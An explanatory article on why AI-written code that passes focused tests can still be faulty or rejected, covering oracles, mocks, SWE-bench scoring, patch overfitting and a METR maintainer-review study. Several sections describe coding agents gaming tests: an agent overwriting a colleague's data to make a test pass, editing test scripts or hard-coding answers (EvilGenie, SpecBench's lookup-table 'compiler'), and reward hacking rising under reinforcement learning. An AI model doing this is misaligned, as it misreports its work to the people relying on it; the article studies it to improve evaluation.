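# Why AI-generated code can pass a narrow test and still be unacceptable

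## What does it mean for generated code to pass a focused test?

AI-generated code is code written by a language model, either in a single answer or while working as a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Examples include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Developers judge AI-generated code much as they judge each other's. They run automated tests, and someone may read the change before it is added to the project. Tests are easy to repeat, so agents run them as they work, and many published rankings of coding models are based on them.

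Code that passes one test can still have serious faults. It may break the structure that keeps a project maintainable, rely on an unsafe call, or fail as soon as a customer tries to use it. Whether the agent acted acceptably is a separate question, because it may do something unacceptable, such as altering other people's data, while producing faultless code.

### Inputs, outputs and oracles

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs other code and checks the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Its running example is a function that should return true for leap years. When the tester runs it on 1900, it returns false. This is correct because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also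 divisible by 400, but the oracle needs some source for the correct answer.

The most common oracle is an assertion, a line of code that states a condition and makes the test fail if the condition is false. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in a Google book on software engineering, gives a minimal example in which the test tells a calculator to subtract 5 from 2 and asserts that the result equals −3. An oracle can also be a second program that should give the same answer, or a person looking at the screen.

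Two identical assertions can deserve different amounts of trust if one encodes a written requirement and the other encodes a language model's guess at the requirement. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles, the checks that decide whether code behaves correctly, by this source of authority. Their ranking of sources by trustworthiness is a conceptual argument, and they did not measure error rates. They found that just over half of the work they reviewed used no specification to judge correctness. An oracle derived from existing code accepts whatever that code does now, so it catches later changes but not existing bugs. The source of an oracle matters for coding agents because they often write the tests as well as the code.

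A focused test, or narrow test, checks one behaviour of one part of a program. Most are also functional tests, which check whether the code does what someone asked for, but not how it is written or what else it affects.

### Test levels and mocks

Developers sort tests by how much of the system they check. A unit test covers a small piece, such as one function. An integration test covers the interaction between a few components, such as a server and its database. An end-to-end test runs the assembled application from the outside, as a user or client would. Developers disagree about the boundaries between these categories. The software writer Martin Fowler complained in 2021 that arguments about the right mix of tests are hard to follow because it is unclear how people distinguish unit tests from integration tests.

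Bender suggests a mix of 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests as a very rough guideline. Unit tests are fast and stable, and when one fails, the engineer knows where to look. But they cannot verify interactions between components, such as a contract between two systems that different teams built. Bender also distinguishes the code a test runs from the code it validates. A test may run a hundred lines and check only a single value at the end, leaving the other effects of those lines unchecked.

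Real components are often too slow, expensive or unpredictable to use in a test, so developers replace them with stand-ins. Trenk and Bly's *Test Doubles*, from the same book, describes a shop that charges credit cards. A test that made real charges would cost money on every run, so the stand-in for the card service has a charge function that returns "true" without charging anything. A test using this stand-in can show that the shop's code turns down an expired card, because that decision happens before any charge, but it can't show that a real charge would go through.

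Such a stand-in is strictly called a "test double", and a "mock" is one kind of double, but here "mock" has its everyday meaning of any test double. How much a test with a mock can establish depends on how closely the mock resembles the real component. Graves explains in *Larger Testing* how the two can differ. The engineer who writes the unit test usually defines the mock too, but did not write the component it replaces. If she misunderstands that component, she makes the same mistake in her code and her mock, and the test passes because the two match. The real component may also change later, with nothing to signal that the mock is out of date.

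Coding agents add mocks to tests more often than other committers do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They detected mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so the figures measure how often stand-ins were added, not whether any particular one was a poor choice. They also identified agents from each commit's author fields, so agent-written code committed under a developer's name alone counts as human.

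### How SWE-bench turns tests into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed method for scoring the answers. One widely used design is that of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which builds its tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. On GitHub, an issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. A patch is a set of edits to existing code, and a pull request is a patch that someone submits for review.

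Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the human fix, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. After further checks, 2,294 tasks remained.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The human fix and its tests stay hidden. The model returns a patch, and the scoring program then works through these steps:

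1. It checks out a fresh copy of the old code and installs it.
2. It adds the tests from the human pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch.
4. It runs the tests and compares the results with two lists.

The first list, FAIL_TO_PASS, holds the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. These check the behaviour that the issue asked for. The second, PASS_TO_PASS, holds tests that passed both before and after the fix, and these check that a patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, so a patch that fails even one test gets no credit.

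The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, and the human fix changes about 15 lines in a single function. So in a typical task, only one test directly checks the new behaviour. The other 51 come only from the test files that the human pull request edited, not the project's full test suite.

In 2023 the best model in the main experiment, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the top result on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness, was 80.9%. The tasks and the tools around the models differ between the two figures, but the rise is far too large for those differences alone to explain.

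A score based on passing tests can be too high or too low. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that a patch may pass the supplied tests but introduce new bugs that those tests do not cover, which would make scores too high. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) adds that a passing patch can also have quality problems, such as duplicated logic and poor error handling.

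Scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found material flaws in the tests or task description for 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI uses "narrow test cases" to mean tests that are too strict in this way, whereas people usually call a test narrow because it checks too little.

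OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, partly because of the flawed tests and partly because every leading model it checked had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). That advice lasted only until July, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

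Some newer benchmarks go beyond functional tests. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, grades each solution against weighted criteria for whether a project could accept the change. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero overall. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, the highest result Cognition lists.

### A constructed example: cancelling an order

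The following example is a constructed one; no real shop or model produced it. An online shop needs a new feature: "let a customer cancel an order". The team gives a coding agent this focused test, in the programming language Python:

```python
def test_cancel_order():
    db = InMemoryDatabase()
    db.save(Order(id=17, customer_id=4, payment_id="P90", status="paid"))
    admin_payments = Mock()

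    cancel_order(4, {"order_id": 17}, db, admin_payments)

    assert db.get_order(17).status == "cancelled"
```

The test creates a small temporary database with one order in it, number 17, which belongs to customer 4. A mock takes the place of the payment system. The test then calls the cancel function on behalf of customer 4, and the last line is the oracle. The agent writes a web handler, which is the function that runs on the server when a request arrives from the shop's website:

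```python
def cancel_order(caller_id, fields, db, admin_payments):
    order = db.get_order(fields["order_id"])
    admin_payments.refund(order.payment_id)
    order.status = "cancelled"
    db.save(order)
```

It also adds a button to the order page, with this JavaScript behind it:

```javascript
cancelButton.onclick = () =>
  fetch("/orders/cancel", {
    method: "POST",
    body: JSON.stringify({ orderId: 17 })
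  });
```

The test passes and runs every line of `cancel_order`, so a code coverage tool would report 100% for the function. The feature still has three faults.

The handler writes the new status straight to the database. The shop already has a service layer, a set of functions that every other part of the program is supposed to use to change an order, and its cancel function also puts the goods back into stock. Because the new code bypasses this layer, order 17 is cancelled but its goods stay off the stock count, and in time the website shows items as sold out that are still in the warehouse. The rule that handlers must go through the service layer is an architectural boundary, meaning a rule about which parts of a program may depend on, call or store data in which others. The assertion checks only the order's status, so the missing stock cannot make it fail. The benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026)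 contains examples from real code of repairs that pass the functional test but violate a stated requirement of the project.

The function issues refunds through `admin_payments`, the shop staff's interface, which can refund any payment. It receives the caller's identity as `caller_id` but never compares it with the customer number on the order. Anyone with an account could send the number of a stranger's order and have it cancelled and refunded. The test doesn't reveal this because its caller owns the order, and the mock accepts the refund call without moving any money.

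The button for cancelling an order does not work. The page sends a field named `orderId`, but the handler looks for `order_id`, so the request ends in an error. The handler's test still passes because it calls the handler directly with the right field name. A separate test of the page could also pass if its mock of the server accepted any field name. An end-to-end test that followed the customer's user flow, from opening the order to clicking the button and seeing the order cancelled, would expose the mismatch.

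### Two senses of "tool path"

A tool path is the set of commands, interfaces, credentials and permissions through which a program or an agent reaches a result. In the cancel-order code, the refund runs through an administrator's interface. That path is part of the finished program, so the program will use it each time a customer cancels an order. A reviewer can find it by reading the patch.

The agent has its own tool path, meaning what it did while writing the code. Suppose the test ran against a database shared by the whole team, which Bender advises against, and a colleague had marked order 17 as shipped for her own work. A correct cancel function would reject a shipped order, so the test would fail even though the code was right. An agent with write access could set the order back to "paid" with one command. The test would then pass and the patch would be sound, but the agent would have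 overwritten a colleague's data without asking.

An agent can just as easily keep to the files and commands it has permission to use and still write the handler with the unguarded refund. Reading the patch would reveal the refund but not the altered database. SWE-bench has the same limitation by design, because its scoring program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code and never examines how the agent produced it. To judge the agent's conduct, a reviewer needs its trajectory, the recorded sequence of its steps, including the commands it ran and their results.

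## Why does a passing test leave so much undecided?

Even a full record of the agent's steps would leave much about the patch undecided, because the patch can still have faults in anything the test does not check.

### Plausible and correct patches

Years before language models could write useful patches, researchers met this problem in automated program repair, a field that builds software to fix bugs in other software. A common kind of repair tool generates many small edits to a faulty program and keeps an edit if the program then passes all its tests. The developers of GenProg, one of the best-known tools, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

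Qi, Long and colleagues checked those fixes in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch "plausible" if it gave the right output for every input in the tests, and "correct" only if it removed the bug. For 37 of the 55 bugs, GenProg's patches were not even plausible, because some of the test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not its output. GenProg had correct patches for 2 of the 105 bugs. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for 3, compared with 2 for GenProg.

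GenProg's crude search explains part of this, but people make the same kind of mistake. In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 faulty student programs from an introductory course for *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* Each program had two independent test suites, one for a repair tool to use in building its patch and one for the researchers to use in judging it. Patches that passed the first suite often failed parts of the second. The researchers called this overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting the examples at hand and failing on new ones. The students' own fixes overfit too, and the tools did no worse. The programs were tiny (the instructor's versions ran from 13 to 24 lines), so the overfitting rates may not apply to large projects.

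Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but the distinction still applies. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, though the point has none. With evaluation off, the function that looks for an imaginary part always returned something that Python treats as true, so the check always failed. The human fix corrected the check, while the patch from CodeStory, a coding agent, skipped it whenever evaluation was off. That removed the reported error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let SymPy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

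### Many programs fit the same test

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example decides whether a customer may cancel an order from four yes/no facts: whether the caller owns the order, whether it is paid, whether it has shipped, and whether the goods are custom-made. These facts can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A cancellation rule either allows or refuses cancellation in each of the 16 cases, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

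The team's test checks that an owner can cancel a paid, unshipped, standard order, that a stranger can't cancel it, and that the owner can't cancel it once it has shipped. The test fixes three of the rule's 16 answers and leaves 13 open, so 2¹³ = 8,192 different rules pass it. Only one of them is the rule the shop wants. Another lets customers cancel orders for custom-made goods that the shop cannot resell.

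Each extra case in the test halves the number of rules that fit, but only a test of all 16 cases leaves just one. Testing every case is practical with four inputs, but 30 yes/no inputs produce more than a billion cases, and real inputs include text, dates and whole databases.

If an agent picked one of the 8,192 rules at random, it would get about half of the 13 untested cases wrong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied a larger version of this puzzle with small neural networks in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). Their rules had seven yes/no inputs, and so 128 cases, and they trained each network on 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit those 64 cases, and a random choice among them does no better than guessing on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple, because they have a built-in bias towards simple rules, but they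 did poorly when it was very complex. The networks weren't writing code, but the result is a reason for caution with business rules, which tend to become more complex as they gain exceptions.

Coding agents work from the task description and the surrounding code, and their training on other people's code makes some choices far more likely than others. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked four models to add an endpoint, an address to which other programs send requests, to a small project. The researchers had removed every relevant example from the project, and the task didn't specify whether the endpoint should return an item's ID as a number or as text. Each model chose a number in more than half of its sessions.

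A shared default helps if it is what the project needs. But if the project's other programs expect text, all four models would tend to make the same mistake, so a second model's agreement would be weak evidence that the first was right.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models fill such gaps correctly. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure fell to 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations and so resemble the exceptions that a short test tends to leave out. After a model update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.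 The models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and none of the tasks involved writing a patch, so current coding agents may guess considerably better.

### Requirements that the output does not show

Even a test of all 16 cases would check only the function's return value. Two versions of the cancellation check could pass it and still differ in ways that matter to the shop. One might read the order through the service layer with the customer's permissions. The other might log in to the database as an administrator, copy the customer's address into a log file, and depend on a package that nobody at the shop has vetted.

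Each new test input removes some of the 8,191 wrong rules that pass the test, but no input can separate two programs that return the same answers. Castle and Rubeck point out in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) that two patches can reach the same expected output by following different policies. For example, if an account is five euros short, one patch might correct the faulty entry and another might add a balancing entry. Both produce the same balance, but an auditor would treat them very differently.

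A developer can test for such things by listing a module's imports, running the code under a restricted account or inspecting the log, but someone has to think of each of these extra checks.

Functional tests do catch some badly built code by accident. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared correct solutions with false passes on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. False passes here are solutions that passed the original tests but failed HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same exercises. They followed the prompt's naming and commenting rules less often than correct solutions did, so a stricter functional test would remove some untidy code along with the wrong code. But this is only a correlation in short functions, and it gives little reason to expect a functional test to catch an unvetted package.

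### Rules that nobody wrote down

Castle and Rubeck describe patches that match the local style, pass the tests and break a rule that only the experts in the business know. They saw this while building a system for a company whose specialists corrected its outputs by hand. The specialists could recognise a wrong result before anyone had stated the rule it broke. People often discover that they have such a rule only when they see something break it.

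Castle and Rubeck tested their remedy of turning each correction into a written rule on a synthetic application with GPT-5.4-mini. Of 14 prepared cases, 8 exposed a missing or mistaken rule. A version built from only the 8 corrected examples passed all 8, but it passed only 14 of 21 held-out cases. A version rebuilt from the written rules passed 17. This was a single run with one model, and the three-case difference is small. Still, the first version clearly reproduced every approved example without capturing the rules behind them.

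Existing code can supply some unwritten rules, though it may support more than one reading. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Jinja, a Python library that fills in page templates. Several of its filters (small functions that transform a value) take a list and return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. Other filters that take a list do not. An agent that had read only the first group could reasonably conclude that every filter should return "undefined" for empty input.

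Sometimes the hidden test checks a rule that the agent never sees, and the agent's code visibly fails. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found many such tests in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks similar to SWE-bench. Where they could, they added the missing requirement to the task description. On the repaired tasks, a small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven, because the model could already write the code and had lacked only the information. When a rule is missing from both the description and the test, no test fails, and the mistake enters the project unnoticed.

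### Mocks and small fixtures

A fixture is the prepared data that a test starts from. The cancel-order test has a very small one, a database with a single order in it. This function would pass:

```python
def cancel_order(caller_id, fields, db, admin_payments):
    for order in db.all_orders():
        order.status = "cancelled"
        db.save(order)
```

Code that cancels every order in the shop can pass a test for cancelling order 17 if that is the only order in the test database. Adding a second order to the fixture and asserting that its status had not changed would expose the fault.

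A competent agent is unlikely to write this function, but Stroebl and colleagues found less obvious versions of the same problem in real model output. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A solution converted fractions to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, which the original tests didn't include. A third gave the right answers but used a loop that became very slow on long inputs, so it passed the original tests, which used short inputs, but timed out on the extended ones.

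Mocks also remove conditions that the code will face in real use. The mock payment system in the cancel-order test answers immediately and never fails. A real one may carry out a refund and then lose the connection before it can confirm. If the customer clicks again, code without protection against repeated requests may pay the refund twice. Rerunning the test can't expose this bug, because the mock never loses the connection.

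### What happens when tests select the patch

Agents rarely stop at one attempt. If the tests fail, the agent usually tries again, so the tests end up choosing which patch survives.

Suppose 40% of an agent's patches are acceptable, and the test passes 95% of the acceptable patches and 50% of the unacceptable ones. Out of 100 patches, 40 × 0.95 = 38 acceptable ones and 60 × 0.50 = 30 unacceptable ones pass. So 38 of the 68 passing patches, about 56%, are acceptable.

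Suppose the agent writes a new patch each time the test fails, and every attempt has the same odds. The patch that finally passes still has a 30 in 68 chance of being bad, or about 44%. With five attempts, the share of tasks that end with a passing patch rises from 68% to 99.7%, which would look like a large improvement to a team watching only the pass rate. Nearly all of the 32 tasks in 100 that would have failed openly now end with a passing patch, but some of those patches are bad. The number of tasks that end with an acceptable patch rises from 38 to about 56, and the number that end with a bad one rises from 30 to about 44.

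The result is worse if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 70% of patches acceptable, and half are hard, with 10% acceptable. The average is still 40%, and a single attempt gives the same figures as before. But 81.5% of easy tasks pass at the first attempt, compared with 54.5% of hard ones, so 71% of the tasks that go to a second attempt are hard. Because most passing patches for hard tasks are unacceptable, 58% of the patches that pass at the second attempt are unacceptable.

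| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing patch, equal difficulty | Share of those patches that are bad | Tasks with a passing patch, mixed difficulty | Share of those patches that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 44.1% | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 89.8% | 44.1% | 87.9% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 44.1% | 99.0% | 50.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 44.1% | 100% | 50.5% |

Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on HumanEval, where the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models. They also asked when retrying stops being worthwhile, counting a correct solution as a gain of 1 and a false pass as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. In the equal-difficulty example above, the break-even loss is 38/30, or about 1.27. If the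 harm from a bad patch is more than 1.27 times the benefit of a good one, the team is better off not using the agent under these conditions.

How much the share worsens depends on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues sorted SWE-Gym tasks by how often a small model passed them, and found that wrong patches made up 19% to 36% of the passing ones at every level, including the easiest. The calculation also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, whereas a real agent reads the failure message and revises its code. The agent may use the message to find the true cause or to fit the code to that one test.

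Research on automated program repair shows an extreme case of the same selection problem. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the patches within reach of two repair tools for 69 bugs. In most projects, plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests, outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to a thousand to one. Letting the tools try more kinds of edit brought correct patches for more bugs within reach, but the tools often found fewer correct patches. They spent longer testing candidates and were more likely to reach a wrong patch that passed before a right one. In the PHP project, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other, the ratio was only tens to one.

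A stricter test can lower the share of passing patches that are unacceptable, which retrying can't do. If unacceptable patches in the first example passed 10% of the time instead of 50%, that share would fall from 44% to about 14%. It also matters whether the agent saw the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should separate the tests that influenced the choice of patch from those run only after the choice was final.

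### Overfitting and deliberate gaming

In all the examples so far, the code could be an honest attempt at the task that fails outside the test. An agent can also game the test, which means exploiting it to pass without doing the work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to provoke this, gives agents a programming problem in a folder with a test script and a file of test cases. An agent can write the expected answers into its solution, have the solution read them from the file, or edit the test script so that it always passes. To catch copied answers, the benchmark holds back 30% of the cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

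*The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies changes to the tests or their expected outputs as tampering with the oracle, and treats code specialised to the visible tests as a separate behaviour. The difference matters to a reviewer because copied answers are a fault in the finished code that reading the patch will usually reveal, while changing a test without permission is misconduct by the agent, even if the rest of its code is right.

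*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents' results depend on the tests they can see. Its 30 large tasks range from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combine the same features without adding new requirements. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and nearly all came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests.

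In the clearest case of gaming, Codex had to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

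Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", but when they inspected it, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together, so the gap is better evidence of overfitting than of deliberate exploits. In one database task, grouping and joining tables each worked alone, but a query that used both failed because the grouping code could not find the columns the join had added. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

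Adding visible tests for combined features narrowed the gap in a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

Training that rewards passing tests may make gaming them more common. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

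## How often is code that passes wrong or rejected?

Deliberate exploits are rare compared with honest attempts that pass a test but fail a fuller check. Researchers have compared the behaviour of passing patches with that of the human fix, and the results suggest that roughly one passing patch in ten was wrong. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected about half of the passing patches they were asked about. Both figures come from 2024 and 2025 agents on SWE-bench Verified, so they do not describe the best current agents.

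### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request edited. Wang and colleagues ran every developer test in each project on all 877 passing patches from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands). They discarded unstable tests and tests of coding conventions such as trailing spaces, then counted a patch as wrong if it failed any remaining test that the human fix passed. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. CodeStory's score fell from 62.2% to 57.0%, and the other two agents' scores fell by 4.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

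One of CodeStory's failures was in Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to bring back an older way of encoding session data, the information a site keeps about a visitor between page loads. The new encoder passed the tests in the edited files, but a test in another file failed, apparently because Django's existing decoder could not read the new encoder's output.

Running the full test suite is an easy remedy for this weakness, though it still leaves the faults that no existing test covers.

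### How PatchDiff compares two patches

To look for those faults, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a program that writes new tests to separate an agent's patch from the human one. It works as follows:

1. It runs the developers' tests on both patched versions and records which functions lead to the changed code. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
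2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how an existing test reaches the function. It asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and requests ten candidates.
3. If a candidate does not separate the patches and fails with both, the model gets two rounds to repair it.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

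Ordinary test generators try to run as much of the code as possible, whereas PatchDiff looks for differences in behavior. On 133 patches, PatchDiff found a difference for 56, and two ordinary generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. The comparison somewhat favors PatchDiff, because Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for only 40.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of all 877 patches. The developers' full test suite would have exposed only about one in six of these. A difference is not always a fault, since the human fix may include choices that nobody asked for, so Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify what should happen.

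One undecided case came from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user had reported an error when saving a chart object to a file. With CodeStory's patch, the saved object loaded without its canvas, the surface on which the chart is drawn. The human fix kept the canvas available. The user had not specified in the issue whether the canvas should be available after loading.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and 6 fixed only part of the problem. Three made an unnecessary and harmful change, such as repeating a line that added an item to a list, so the item appeared twice. The last two contained plain errors. One referred to an undefined exception type and passed because no test reached that line. Half of the 22 passed every test the developers had written.

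If 22 in 77 of the 260 patches PatchDiff flagged were wrong, about 74 of them were wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full developer suite, but PatchDiff did not flag them. That gives a rough error rate of 11% for all passing patches, or about 97 of 877. These wrong patches raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

That estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. PatchDiff also relied on GPT-4o mini, a small model even then, which probably missed some differences. The sample was only 77 patches, and the researchers put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way.

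Some tools produced more of the flagged patches than others. LearnByInteract scored 7.2 points higher than OpenHands, but its lead shrinks to 2.2 points without the patches that behaved differently from the human fix.

### What maintainers would merge

A project may refuse a patch that behaves exactly like the human fix. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed AI patches much as they would any pull request. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

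The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted about 68% of these, or roughly 32. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to something they would merge. Much of the disagreement was therefore about finishing touches.

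METR treated 68% as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted a model's patch on 34% of the tasks, METR reported 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. The gap appeared in all three projects, and METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

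The adjustment is only approximate because it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they mistakenly accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were acceptable (0.41 × 0.68 + 0.59 × 0.10 ≈ 0.34), so the 50% figure would be too high.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By the usual formula, its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a raw 34% could correspond to an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty. But its general result does not depend on the exact baseline. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a fairly low bar, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

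### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the issue, or solved it but broke other code. These are false passes of the kind that PatchDiff is used to find. Other patches worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's standards. A better functional test would not have caught these, which is one reason METR's rejection rate is so much higher than the 11% from Wang and colleagues. The two studies also used different agents and projects, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the share of patches that work but are badly written.

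The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the issue. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The change was mostly that fewer patches failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

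METR does not present these results as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after feedback. The maintainers were comparing the agents' first attempts with finished human patches that projects had merged. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers did not have the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, the issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had merged years before.

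### The effect on time horizons

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about the study, the horizon falls from 50 minutes to 8 minutes if success means a maintainer's approval instead of passing tests.

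A time horizon is very sensitive to the definition of success because the success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose the rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If a stricter standard then takes 25 points off the rate at every length, the task length with a 50% success rate moves back by two and a half doublings, which makes the horizon nearly six times shorter. A sixfold drop in the horizon can therefore describe the same data as losing half of the passing patches, though it sounds far worse.

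### The dispute over progress

Test scores clearly rose over the period METR covered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63. METR found that maintainer acceptance rose too, but by 9.6 percentage points a year less than test scores (standard error 5.5), and it called the evidence weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

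Entropic Thoughts argues that acceptance has not risen since early 2025. The author compared how well a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line fit METR's data. He or she left out one data point at a time, fitted each model to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the missing point. The flat line had the lowest squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the steady rise (0.0129). The author concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

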